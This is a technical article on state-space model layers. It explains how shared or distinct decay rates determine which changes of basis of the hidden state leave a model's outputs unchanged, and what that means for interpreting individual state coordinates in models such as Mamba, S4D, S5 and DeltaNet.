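# Shared decay rates in state-space models and the freedom to rotate the hidden state

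## Hidden states, decay rates and what makes a basis privileged

A state-space model (SSM) is a neural-network layer for sequences that stores information about earlier inputs in a fixed number of values, called the hidden state. At each step (in a language model, each token of text), the layer updates the state by a linear rule and computes an output from it. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, keep a separate entry for every earlier token, so their memory grows with the text. A hidden state stays the same size, so long inputs take less memory and computation. Several recent language models combine SSM and transformer layers or use no transformer layers at all. *LinQuant* (Tumma, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) studies three models that use linear recurrences of this kind: Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear.

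Someone who wants to know what such a model has stored might examine its state one number at a time. Whether this makes sense depends largely on how fast the different numbers decay.

### The recurrence

In the notation that Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, uses, the layer first updates its state,

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t u_t,

and then computes its output from the new state:

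y_t = C_t h_t.

Here h_t is the state after step t, a column of N numbers. The input u_t and the output y_t are, for now, single numbers. The transition matrix A_t multiplies the old state, the write vector B_t places the input in the state, and the read vector C_t reads the output from it. (Rochau's version has one more term, D_t u_t, which carries the input straight to the output. It bypasses the state, so it does not matter here.)

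Take the smallest case, a state with one coordinate that starts at 0. Let A_t be 0.9 at every step, let B_t and C_t be 1, and feed in the inputs 1, 0, 2:

- h_1 = 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1
- h_2 = 0.9 × 1 + 0 = 0.9
- h_3 = 0.9 × 0.9 + 2 = 2.81

By the third step, the first input has shrunk to 0.81. The factor 0.9 is the coordinate's decay rate, or decay for short. Despite the name, a high decay means slow forgetting. Half of an input is gone after six or seven steps at a decay of 0.9, and after 69 steps at 0.99.

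Writing out the steps in the same way for a larger state gives the weight with which the input at step s enters the output at a later step t:

C_t A_t A_(t-1) … A_(s+1) B_s.

*State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II*, a blog post on the theory behind the Mamba-2 architecture, arranges these weights in a triangular matrix and treats the whole SSM as multiplication by it. Each weight is a single number, a sum over all the state coordinates. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could at best recover the weights, and many different sets of coordinates give the same weights.

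### Diagonal transitions and eigenspaces

A full N-by-N transition matrix lets every coordinate of the hidden state affect every other. Most SSMs in use have a diagonal matrix instead, with N decay rates on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each coordinate then decays at its own rate, unaffected by the others, and a step takes N multiplications rather than N².

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. All the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue, together with the zero vector, form an eigenspace. The eigenvalues of a diagonal transition matrix are the decays.

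With decays 0.9 and 0.5, the vector (1, 1) becomes (0.9, 0.5) after one step, which turns it towards the first axis. Only vectors along one of the two axes keep their direction, so there are two eigenspaces, each a line. With decays 0.9 and 0.9, the same vector becomes (0.9, 0.9), which is shorter but points in the same direction. Every other vector also keeps its direction, so the eigenspace is the whole plane. A state with decays 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 has two eigenspaces, a plane and a line.

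How much a model loses when its transition matrix A must be diagonal depends on whether A changes over time. A time-invariant model, such as the early and influential SSM S4, uses the same A, B and C at every step and loses almost nothing. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) explains that one can write A as WΛW⁻¹ with Λ diagonal, after at most an arbitrarily small change to A's entries, and then run the recurrence in the new coordinates W⁻¹h. The decays may be complex numbers, in which case a pair of real coordinates rotates as it shrinks. The examples here use only real decays.

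A selective model computes its decays, write vectors or read vectors from the input. Mamba, the SSM that popularized this idea, derives a positive step size Δ_t from the current token and sets each decay to exp(Δ_t a), where a is a learned negative number. With a = −0.1, a step size of 0.1 gives a decay of 0.99, which leaves the state almost unchanged. A step size of 10 gives 0.37, so one token removes most of the old state. Because the transition differs from token to token, a single change of basis has to diagonalize all the transitions at once. Rochau gives the classical theorem that this is possible exactly when each transition is diagonalizable and every two of them commute, meaning that the order of applying them makes no difference. The three generations of Mamba meet this condition, as do many related designs. In general, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 do not, since their transitions also mix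 coordinates in a direction that depends on the token.

In a selective model, two coordinates might decay at the same rate on one token and at different rates on the next. For the recurrence to treat them alike, their decay rates must match at every step and for every input.

### Heads, and linear attention as the same recurrence

So far the input has been one number per step, but a layer in a language model receives a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The layer splits this vector into groups of channels and runs a separate recurrence, called a head, for each group. In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head share the same transition, write vector and read vector, but each channel has its own N state numbers. The channels' states form a matrix when stacked as rows.

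Linear attention arrives at the same matrix from the side of the transformer. In ordinary attention each token produces three vectors: a key, a value and a query. The output for the current token is an average of the earlier values, in which a value counts for more when its key has a large dot product with the current query. Ordinary attention passes those dot products through a nonlinear function, the softmax. Linear attention leaves the softmax out, and the sum over past tokens then collapses into a running total. In the form that Tumma and colleagues use,

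S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ,  o_t = S_t q_t,

where v_t k_tᵀ is the matrix of all products of a value entry with a key entry.

Keys work as addresses for the values stored in the state. Suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value (5, 2), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (3, 7). After both tokens, the state has the rows (5, 3) and (2, 7). The query (1, 0) returns the first value, (0, 1) returns the second, and (0.5, 0.5) returns their average, (4, 4.5).

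At each step, a single row of S_t gains the key multiplied by the matching entry of the value, and the output for that row is its dot product with the query. This is the SSM recurrence with the key as the write vector, the query as the read vector, the value entry as the input, and the identity as the transition. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, worked out the general connection between SSMs and variants of attention and used it to design Mamba-2.

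The state of a head thus has two dimensions with different jobs. The key axis, of length D_k, is the one that write and read vectors address. The value axis, of length D_v, holds the stored content. Decay enters along the key axis, as a diagonal matrix Λ_t that multiplies the old state from the right:

S_t = S_(t-1) Λ_t + v_t k_tᵀ.

If Λ_t is a single number times the identity matrix, the head has a scalar decay and its whole state fades at the same rate. If the diagonal entries can differ, the head has per-channel decay and each column of S_t fades at its own rate. Among current designs, Gated DeltaNet has a scalar decay, and Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrence in Kimi Linear, has a separate decay for each key channel. Before writing, both also erase part of what the state already holds under the current key. Anyone who reads values out of a real model should check how its code orients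 the matrix. *LeapQuant* (2026), a method for storing such states in fewer bits, puts keys down the rows and values across the columns, which is the transpose of the layout above.

"Coordinate 17" of a matrix-shaped state could therefore mean key channel 17 or value channel 17. In the recurrence above, decay rates can differ between key channels but not between value channels, because all the entries in a column decay at the same rate.

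### What makes a basis privileged

A basis is a choice of axes, and a vector's coordinates are its positions along them. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, faced the question of which axes to use in transformers before they faced it in SSMs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call a basis privileged when something in a model's architecture "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. Their standard example of what encourages this alignment is an activation function like ReLU, which works on one coordinate at a time and replaces negative numbers with zero. In their account, the activations inside a transformer's feed-forward layers have a privileged basis, while its keys, queries,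 values and residual stream (the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to) do not.

A two-dimensional example shows when the choice of axes matters. If a network holds the vector (1, −1) and reads it with the linear weights (3, 1), the output is 3 − 1 = 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the vector to (1.41, 0) and the weights to (1.41, 2.83), but the output is still 2, so it can't be used to tell which axes the network used. If a ReLU is added before the weights, it changes (1, −1) to (1, 0) in the original axes, and the output becomes 3. In the rotated axes, the ReLU leaves (1.41, 0) unchanged because neither entry is negative, and the output stays at 2. The two networks now compute different functions because they apply the ReLU in different axes.

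Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the same argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's input. Applying any invertible matrix M to the embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow leaves the model identical but makes its coordinates "totally different". They add that a privileged basis only makes it reasonable to ask what a coordinate means, and does not guarantee that each coordinate represents a single feature. In practice, coordinates often respond to several unrelated features.

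Architecture alone does not determine whether a basis is privileged. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a transformer with 200 million parameters, whose residual stream should have had no special axes by the argument above. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. The paper measured this effect with kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The activations had a kurtosis far above 3 in the model's own coordinates, and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

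Yet the model did not depend on those axes. Rotating all the weights of a version with a rotation-neutral normalization step barely changed its loss. Models trained with random rotations built in around the residual stream did as well as the original, and the heavy tails disappeared from the stream. The paper suggests, without claiming proof, that the most likely cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so favours whatever axes the weights are stored in. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the privileged basis vanishes when plain stochastic gradient descent replaces Adam. This is direct evidence on the suspected cause, though it comes from a small model trained on simple stories.

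It makes sense to call a basis privileged when the architecture or the training treats its axes differently from other directions. Rotating the axes changes what the model computes if an activation function singles them out. If only the optimizer does, the coordinates may look striking, but a rotated copy of the model will still behave the same.

### Can one say what coordinate 17 stores?

An SSM state resembles the residual stream in that only linear maps carry it from step to step. Unlike the residual stream, it is multiplied by a transition matrix at every step, and a diagonal matrix with unequal entries treats the axes differently.

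Suppose coordinates 17 and 18 of a hidden state have decays 0.9 and 0.5, and we instead describe the pair by its sum and difference, each divided by √2 to preserve lengths. Rochau proves that any fixed invertible change of coordinates like this one leaves the outputs unchanged, provided the transition, write and read matrices all change to match. But the new pair's transition matrix has 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, so each new coordinate feeds into the other at every step. An SSM whose code stores only a list of decays could not express this version of the model. In the original plane, coordinate 17 is the only direction that decays at 0.9. That is a reason to think it is a real part of the model, which any faithful description would have to include.

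If both decays are instead 0.9, the sum and the difference also decay at 0.9, without leaking into each other. The transition matrix stays the same, and only the write and read vectors need adjusting. If coordinate 17 had tracked whether the text is inside a quotation, and coordinate 18 whether the sentence is a question, each new coordinate would respond to both. The recurrence gives no reason to prefer either description. The state still holds the same information, and we can still say that some direction in it tracks quotations, but the claim that a coordinate does so looks doubtful.

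When a whole head shares one scalar decay, the freedom to rotate seems to extend to the entire key axis. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* shows that the decays then factor out of the weight formula. The write and read vectors enter only through their dot product, which stays the same when both are rotated together.

Both descriptions use one fixed change of axes. This restriction matters because decays would be meaningless if the axes could move with the input. Rochau also considers that case. As long as the transitions are invertible, moving axes can turn every decay into 1, whether or not the decays are distinct, but the write and read vectors may then depend on the entire text so far.

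A coordinate is more likely to be interpretable on its own if its decay rate is distinct rather than shared, but the recurrence alone does not settle this. Decays of 0.900 and 0.901 are distinct, but the difference would take hundreds of steps to show. The rest of the layer may also privilege a basis. Tumma and colleagues point out that many of these models pass keys and queries through channel-by-channel convolutions and nonlinear functions before the recurrence, and that these operations generally do not commute with a rotation. And if Adam can make a few coordinates of a residual stream stand out when the architecture does not favor them, it may do the same to a hidden state.

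## Working out which changes of basis the decay rates allow

Suppose a state has three coordinates with decays 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, a write vector b = (1, 2, 1) and a read vector c = (3, 1, 2), all the same at every step. An input from k steps ago then reaches the output with the weight

3 × 1 × 0.9ᵏ + 1 × 2 × 0.9ᵏ + 2 × 1 × 0.5ᵏ = 5(0.9ᵏ) + 2(0.5ᵏ).

The weights are 7 for the current input, 5.5 for the one before it and 4.55 for the one before that. Every invertible change of basis can reproduce these weights if the transition matrix can also change. Far fewer can reproduce them if the decays stay fixed, and the set of allowed changes depends on which decays are equal.

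### Changing coordinates and keeping the output

Let Q be any fixed invertible matrix, and define new coordinates h' by h = Qh'. Substituting this into the recurrence gives

Qh'_t = A_t Q h'_(t-1) + B_t u_t.

Multiplying both sides by Q⁻¹ from the left, and substituting into the output equation too, gives

h'_t = (Q⁻¹A_tQ) h'_(t-1) + (Q⁻¹B_t) u_t,  y_t = (C_tQ) h'_t.

The new model has the transition matrix Q⁻¹A_tQ, the write vector Q⁻¹B_t and the read vector C_tQ. The weight with which an input from step s enters the output at step t is now

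(C_tQ)(Q⁻¹A_tQ)(Q⁻¹A_(t-1)Q) … (Q⁻¹A_(s+1)Q)(Q⁻¹B_s).

Each Q cancels with the Q⁻¹ next to it, which leaves the original weight. If the state does not start at zero, its starting value h_0 must also be converted to Q⁻¹h_0.

Suppose a selective layer computes its write vector B_t from the last four tokens, using the same formula at every step. Rochau proves that, for a fixed Q, the new write vector Q⁻¹B_t depends on the same four tokens, and its formula is also the same at every step. For example, if B_t = Wx_t, where W is a weight matrix and x_t is the layer's input, the new write vector is (Q⁻¹W)x_t, so one can multiply Q⁻¹ into the weights once, before running the model.

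So far Q could be any invertible matrix, which would make every basis as good as every other.

### The commuting rule

A free transformation also has to leave the transition matrices as they were: Q⁻¹A_tQ = A_t at every step and for every input. Multiplying by Q from the left turns this into

A_tQ = QA_t,

so the free transformations are exactly the invertible matrices that commute with every transition.

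When the transitions are diagonal, we can check this condition one entry at a time. Write a_(t,i) for the decay of coordinate i at step t. Multiplying Q by A_t from the left scales row i of Q by a_(t,i), while multiplying from the right scales column j by a_(t,j). The two products therefore agree in row i and column j exactly when

(a_(t,i) − a_(t,j)) Q_ij = 0.

Q_ij must be zero if coordinates i and j have different decays at even one step, but it can be any number if their decays are equal at every step and for every input.

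The coordinates split into decay blocks, with two coordinates in the same block if their decays are always equal. A matrix Q that commutes with every transition then has a square matrix for each block and zeros everywhere else, and it is invertible when all of those square matrices are. Conversely, every matrix of this shape commutes with the transitions, because within a block A_t is a number times the identity.

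Tumma and colleagues state the same condition for rotations of the key axis. The rotation must commute with every decay matrix, and if the decay is a fixed diagonal matrix, the rotation must preserve that matrix's eigenspaces. Rochau calls a decay block a "mask-tie class" and notes that it need not coincide with a head.

The example has two blocks, coordinates 1 and 2 together and coordinate 3 alone. Take the rotation R with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) and apply it to the first two coordinates, so that h' = Rh. (Q is then the inverse of R, which for a rotation is its transpose.) Their write vector changes from (1, 2) to (2.2, 0.4) and their read vector from (3, 1) to (2.6, −1.8). The product of the two is

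2.2 × 2.6 + 0.4 × (−1.8) = 5.72 − 0.72 = 5.

Both decays are still 0.9, so the weights are still 5(0.9ᵏ) + 2(0.5ᵏ).

In the original coordinates, coordinate 1 contributes 3 of the block's total of 5 and coordinate 2 contributes 2. In the rotated coordinates, coordinate 1 contributes 5.72 and coordinate 2 subtracts 0.72. The total is still 5, but its division between the two coordinates depends on the choice of axes.

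Measuring the outputs would not show how the 5 is divided either. The first four weights are 7, 5.5, 4.55 and 3.895. From the third on, each is 1.4 times the previous weight minus 0.45 times the one before that, and the equation x² = 1.4x − 0.45 has the solutions 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who knew there were only two different decays could recover both of them and the totals 5 and 2 from these four numbers alone, but not how the 5 is divided or even how many coordinates share the decay of 0.9.

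One such coordinate would have been enough here, because the write vector always adds twice as much to coordinate 2 as to coordinate 1. If both start at zero, the second is always twice the first. Selective models avoid this redundancy because different tokens write in different directions. The same rotation has to work for all of them, and it does. If another token writes (1, −1) into the block, reading it with (3, 1) gives 2. After the rotation, the write vector is (−0.2, −1.4), and reading it with (2.6, −1.8) also gives 2.

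### Mixing coordinates with different decays

Applying the same rotation to coordinates 1 and 3 turns their part of the transition matrix from a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5 into

| | new coordinate 1 | new coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|
| new coordinate 1 | 0.644 | −0.192 |
| new coordinate 3 | −0.192 | 0.756 |

The off-diagonal entry is −0.48 (minus 0.6 × 0.8) times the difference between the decays, 0.4. It would vanish if the decays were equal.

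A layer that stores only a list of decays has no place for this entry, so someone might rotate only the write and read vectors and leave the decays at 0.9 and 0.5. The weight of the current input would still be 7, because no decay has acted on it yet, but the weight of the previous input would be 6.2 instead of 5.5. A test on a single token would therefore not reveal the mistake.

If we relax the condition and require only that the transitions stay diagonal, each column of Q must be an eigenvector of every transition, so its nonzero entries must all lie within one block. This allows the same matrices as before, plus any renumbering of the coordinates. Tumma and colleagues confirm that permuting the channels within a head preserves the recurrence if the decays move with them. The number in "coordinate 17" is therefore arbitrary, even when the axis is a real feature of the model.

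Some models store transitions that are not diagonal, so one must first find a fixed basis that diagonalizes all of them. As stated earlier, such a basis exists if the transitions commute and each is diagonalizable. To prove this, Rochau picks a finite set of at most N² transitions such that every other transition is a weighted sum of them. A basis that diagonalizes this set also diagonalizes the rest, since a weighted sum of diagonal matrices is diagonal. The decay blocks can then be read from the diagonals in that basis. Two such bases can differ only by a free transformation and a renumbering. None of this depends on the write and read vectors, so two models with the same transitions have the same blocks.

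### Decays that are equal only some of the time

Suppose a selective model sets the decays of coordinates 1 and 2 to 0.9 and 0.9 on one token, and to 0.9 and 0.6 on the next. The rotation R keeps the decay matrix diagonal on the first token, but on the second it creates an off-diagonal entry of −0.144, which is −0.48 times the difference of 0.3. Q has to be the same matrix on both tokens, so these coordinates do not form a block. If the decays on the second token were both 0.3, the rotation would still be allowed. A block's decay can change by any amount between tokens, provided that all the coordinates in the block have the same decay on each token.

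It follows that one token is enough to disprove a block, while agreement on a million tokens does not prove one. Proof has to come from the formula that computes the decays:

- A layer with one scalar decay per head has a block by construction.
- In Mamba's formula exp(Δ_t a), coordinates that share a step size Δ_t have equal decays on one token only if their values of a are equal. Their decays are then equal on every token.
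- Gated linear attention, which adds a separate decay for each key channel to linear attention, computes these decays from the token. A match between two channels on one token says little about the next.

If the formula also depends on the position in the text, two coordinates might have the same decay throughout a short text but different decays in a longer one. Rochau gives the same warning about using short sequences to check whether transitions commute. Training can also separate decays that start out equal, so equal values in the initialization code don't guarantee equal values in the trained model.

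### How much freedom there is

A block of m coordinates contributes an invertible m-by-m matrix to Q, which has m² independent entries. If Q has to be a rotation, its columns must have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. These conditions remove m(m+1)/2 of the m² degrees of freedom and leave m(m−1)/2. Adding up the blocks gives the dimension of the whole set of free transformations. For a state with four coordinates, the possible cases include:

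| Sizes of the decay blocks | Invertible maps: sum of m² | Rotations: sum of m(m−1)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 2, 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |

In the example with decays 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the invertible maps that the decay rates allow have 4 + 1 = 5 free dimensions. Rotations have only one, the angle of rotation in the plane of the first two axes.

When all the decays are distinct, as in the last row, Q is a diagonal matrix, so the directions of the axes are fixed. Each coordinate can still be rescaled by its own factor, and a negative factor flips its sign. In the example, we could store coordinate 3 at ten times its size by writing 10 instead of 1 and reading with 0.2 instead of 2, since the product is 2 either way.

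Even in the favourable case, if coordinate 17 usually holds larger numbers than coordinate 18, that might reflect only a choice of units. The same goes for a coordinate's sign. Comparing a coordinate with itself is safe, because if it is twice as large after one token as after another, it will be twice as large in any units. A coordinate's contribution to the output also doesn't depend on the units, because the scale of the read vector cancels the scale of the state.

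Unlike a real decay, a complex decay acts on a pair of real coordinates, rotating the pair as it shrinks. Rochau shows that a real model which is diagonal over the complex numbers splits, in one fixed real basis, into single coordinates with real decays and pairs of this kind. Except for half turns, a rotation of the plane commutes only with other rotations and with uniform scaling. A pair whose complex decay is not shared therefore has a definite plane but no definite axes within it. Rotating its "real part" and "imaginary part" into each other leaves the pair's transition matrix unchanged, but stretching one relative to the other changes it. For two coordinates that share a real decay, stretching would leave the matrix unchanged too.

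### Why "rotation" is too narrow a word

The commuting rule allows any invertible matrix within a block, and most of these are not rotations, although people commonly speak of the freedom to rotate a hidden state. For example, we could replace coordinate 1 with the sum of coordinates 1 and 2 and keep coordinate 2. The block's write vector becomes (3, 2) and its read vector becomes (3, −2), so their product is still 9 − 4 = 5. The decays do not change. But the perpendicular state vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

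Lengths and angles in the state have no fixed meaning under a general map, because the plain recurrence never uses them. It uses only products of a read vector with a write vector, which stay the same because the two vectors transform in opposite ways. Measuring the cosine similarity of two states, or finding the directions in which states vary most, therefore requires choosing a notion of length that the recurrence does not define.

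Other parts of a layer may supply one. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, give a clear example from DeltaNet, which erases what the state holds under the current key before writing the new value. Its transition matrix is

A_t = I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ,

where k_t is the key and β_t sets the strength of the erasure. Since the key appears in the transition, a change of basis will generally change the transition too. The reasonable thing to ask is that the new transition have the same form, with a new key in place of the old one. An invertible matrix T that acts on the state turns the transition into

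I − β_t (Tk_t)(T⁻ᵀk_t)ᵀ,

where T⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. If T is a rotation or a reflection, T⁻ᵀ equals T, and the result is a DeltaNet transition with the key Tk_t. For other matrices the two vectors generally differ.

With the key (0.6, 0.8), for instance, the matrix k_t k_tᵀ has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Doubling the first coordinate turns these into (0.36, 0.96) and (0.24, 0.64). The product of a vector with its own transpose is always symmetric, and the new matrix is not, so no key could produce it. The outputs would still be right, but DeltaNet's code could not run the model. Tumma and colleagues likewise rule out general rescalings, because preserving the erasure would require the rescaling matrix D to satisfy D²k_t = k_t.

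Normalized keys have a similar effect. Many layers divide each key and query by its length before using it. A rotation preserves lengths, so rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it. Doubling the first entry of the key (0.6, 0.8) before the division gives (1.2, 0.8), which the division turns into about (0.83, 0.55), so the first entry is no longer doubled. A layer can still rescale keys after normalizing them, but only as a separate step, because the rescaling can't be folded into the weights that produce the keys.

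Where both restrictions apply, little freedom is left. In Kimi Delta Attention, each key channel has its own decay and the layer also erases. If all the decays are distinct, the decays require Q to be diagonal and the erasure requires it to preserve lengths, up to one overall factor that can move into the values. That leaves only sign flips. (These counts are for the key axis. The value axis of a matrix-shaped state has a freedom of its own, which comes up again with Mamba-2.)

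### Bases that change with the input

One could object that all of this depends on Q being fixed, since moving axes can turn every decay into 1, as mentioned earlier. To see how, let the basis change at every step, so that h_t = Q_t h'_t. The old state is in the old basis and the new state in the new one, which makes the transition

Q_t⁻¹ A_t Q_(t-1).

If the transitions are invertible, we can choose Q_t to be the product A_t A_(t-1) … A_1 of all the transitions up to step t. Then A_tQ_(t-1) equals Q_t, so the new transition is the identity.

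In the example, Q_t is the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9ᵗ, 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ. The write vector at step t becomes (1/0.9ᵗ, 2/0.9ᵗ, 1/0.5ᵗ) and the read vector becomes (3 × 0.9ᵗ, 0.9ᵗ, 2 × 0.5ᵗ). An input from step s still reaches the output at step t with weight 5(0.9ᵗ⁻ˢ) + 2(0.5ᵗ⁻ˢ). But all three decays are now 1, so the three coordinates form a single block, and the decay rates now allow coordinates 1 and 3 to be mixed.

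Rochau shows that a suitable moving basis can give a model with invertible transitions any nonzero decay rates. A moving basis can even diagonalize DeltaNet's transitions if they are invertible. On this view, decay rates depend on the basis used to describe the model, and it makes no difference whether they are distinct.

The objection is mathematically correct, but the information about the decays moves into the changes of basis. To turn every transition into the identity, Q_t has to equal A_tQ_(t-1) at every step, so apart from the choice of a starting basis, Q_t is the running product of all the transitions since the beginning of the text. A write vector that used to depend on the current token now depends, in general, on every token so far. Rochau's guarantee that the layer uses the same tokens and the same formula as before holds for a fixed basis, but not for this changing one. Even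 in the example, where nothing depends on the text, the write vector now needs a different formula at each step.

A layer could keep the running product in memory and update it at each step. In a model with diagonal transitions, this requires storing one extra number per coordinate and multiplying it by that coordinate's original decay. In the example, these numbers would be multiplied by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 per step, so the extra memory would still contain the original decays and the distinction between them.

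The construction also causes numerical overflow, because the factor 1/0.5ᵗ doubles at every step and exceeds the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers at step 128. Rochau warns that accumulating decays over a whole text in this way is unsuitable in finite precision. Practical implementations do it only within short chunks of text. Tumma and colleagues, for example, first multiply the decay factors into the queries and keys, which can then be rotated inside a chunk even when every channel has its own decay. The state that passes from one chunk to the next stays in the original basis. The construction is impossible if a token can reset a coordinate completely, with a decay of exactly 0, because the transition then has no inverse.

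For interpretation there is a more basic problem. Suppose we remove the decays from the example and then apply the rotation R to coordinates 1 and 3. The new first coordinate is

0.6 h_1 / 0.9ᵗ + 0.8 h_3 / 0.5ᵗ.

This is about 0.67 h_1 + 1.6 h_3 at step 1 and about 1.7 h_1 + 819 h_3 at step 10. In a selective model, the mixture would also differ from text to text. A claim such as "this coordinate tracks quotations" would have to be restated for each position in each text, although it is meant to hold across positions and texts.

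The objection does succeed against a stronger thesis, that a model's input-output behaviour alone determines the axes of its state. Behaviour alone does not determine them if the write and read vectors can depend on the past in any way. Distinct decays single out axes only among fixed bases, and only if the layer computes its write and read vectors from a limited number of recent tokens, using the same formula at every step. The models in question compute them this way, and the restriction to fixed bases seems reasonable because a coordinate has to keep its meaning from one token to the next to be worth interpreting.

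Moving bases do occur in real code, however. In Mamba 3, each token turns pairs of state coordinates by angles that depend on the input, and shrinks all the pairs in a head by the same factor. According to Rochau, the model's GPU code adds up the angles and applies the totals to the write and read vectors instead of turning the state, so the state only shrinks. This moving basis takes little compute because it needs only a running sum of angles for each pair, and its rotations cannot overflow.

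One should work out the blocks from the full transitions, including the angles. The stored state of such a model has a single decay for the whole head, so looking at it alone could make the head seem like one large block. But a fixed mixture of two pairs in the stored state corresponds, in coordinates that do not move, to a mixture that changes whenever the two pairs turn by different angles. One has to undo the accumulated turns before comparing a coordinate at two different steps.

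## Equal decays at initialization and nearly equal decays after training

A decay block requires exactly equal decays within a single state, but papers about SSMs call decays "tied" in two different situations. Sometimes a layer copies the same list of decays to many channels, each with its own state, as when two channels both have the decays 0.9 and 0.5. Sometimes a decay repeats in the list for a single state, as in 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Only repetition creates a decay block. In the copying example, the decays within each channel still differ, so its axes are as fixed as they would be without the other channel.

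The two channels can also be treated as one state of four numbers, with decays 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, which form two blocks of equal decays. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) describes S4 this way, as one large SSM whose matrices have a separate piece for each channel. The commuting rule then allows mixing the first coordinate of one channel with that of the other. But after this mixing, each channel's input would have to enter both states, and in S4 a channel can only write to its own. The freedom is to mix across channels, as along the value axis of a matrix-shaped state, and it does not affect what a coordinate means within a channel.

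If all of S4's channels have copies of the same transition matrix and step size, adding up their states coordinate by coordinate gives the state of a single SSM that receives all the inputs at once. Smith and colleagues used this connection to design S5, which replaces S4's many separate states with one state that has many inputs and outputs.

### Which models start with repeated decays

S4D is the diagonal version of S4. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, propose several formulas for its starting values. Each gives a list of eigenvalues λ_n, which the layer converts into decays with a step size Δ, for example as exp(Δλ_n). Two of the formulas are:

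- S4D-Lin: λ_n = −1/2 + iπn
- S4D-Inv: λ_n = −1/2 + i(N/π)(N/(2n+1) − 1)

A third initialization, S4D-LegS, takes its eigenvalues from HiPPO, a theory of how to summarize an input history in a fixed number of coefficients. Their real parts are also −1/2.

With the exponential conversion, every coordinate shrinks by the same factor, exp(−Δ/2), at each step. But the imaginary parts differ, so each coordinate turns by a different angle. The complex decays are therefore not equal, and the whole state is not one block. The one exception in S4D-Lin is the coordinate at n = 0, where the angle is zero, so its real and imaginary parts have the same real decay and form a block of two.

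Mamba starts from the S4D-Real values −1, −2, −3 and so on. With 16 state coordinates per channel, every channel begins with the same 16 distinct values, −1 to −16. Equal values in different channels rarely produce equal decays, because each channel computes its own step size from the current token. A step size of 0.01 gives decays from 0.990 down to 0.852, and a step size of 0.02 gives decays from 0.980 down to 0.726. Training can also make the initially equal values differ, since Mamba stores a separate number for every coordinate of every channel, as *SpectralGuard* (2026) points out.

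S5 does repeat eigenvalues within a state. Its default starting matrix is HiPPO-N, the reliably diagonalizable part of the HiPPO matrix. On many tasks, Smith and colleagues got better results by dividing the state into J blocks and starting each from the same, smaller HiPPO-N matrix, so that each eigenvalue occurs J times. If the whole state had a single step size, these J copies would form a decay block.

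But S5 learns a separate step size for every coordinate. It draws the starting values at random between 0.001 and 0.1, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so the decays start with sizes between about 0.951 and 0.9995. The chance that two copies of an eigenvalue start with step sizes within 10% of each other is about 4%. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) notes that in S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv the step size controls both how fast a coordinate shrinks and how fast it turns. The same holds for S5, so copies of a complex eigenvalue also turn at different speeds.

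| Starting values | Eigenvalues within one state | Step size | Repeated decays within one state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D-Inv, S4D-LegS | all different | one per channel | no |
| S4D-Lin | all different | one per channel | only the two parts of the n = 0 coordinate |
| S4D-Real, Mamba | −1, −2, …, −N | one per channel; in Mamba, also one per token | no |
| S5 with J blocks | each occurs J times | one per coordinate | no, but they would be with a single step size |

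Replacing S5's single step size with one per coordinate also improved its accuracy on all six tasks of the Long Range Arena, a benchmark with long inputs. Accuracy rose from 82.01% to 85.04% on image classification and from 96.59% to 97.49% on Path-X, the task with the longest inputs. These gains are evidence that a variety of timescales helps. They do not show what happens when training starts with repeated eigenvalues, because both versions had J = 1 and therefore had none.

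### With one input and one output, repeated decays are redundant

An S4D channel is time-invariant and has one input and one output. Gu and colleagues give the weight of an input from k steps ago as

c_1 b_1 a_1ᵏ + c_2 b_2 a_2ᵏ + … + c_N b_N a_Nᵏ,

where a_i is the decay of coordinate i, b_i its write weight and c_i its read weight. If m coordinates have the same decay a, their terms add up to (c_1 b_1 + … + c_m b_m)aᵏ. One coordinate could do the same work if the product of its weights equalled that sum. That is why a single coordinate with a product of 5 could replace the tied pair in the earlier example with decays 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5.

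Control theory has a general test for this kind of waste. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take its state from zero to any chosen value. The inputs can only move the state along the vectors b, Ab, A²b and so on, which in the example are

(1, 2, 1), (0.9, 1.8, 0.5), (0.81, 1.62, 0.25), …

Because the second entry is always twice the first, these vectors span only a plane, and no input sequence can produce the state (1, 0, 0).

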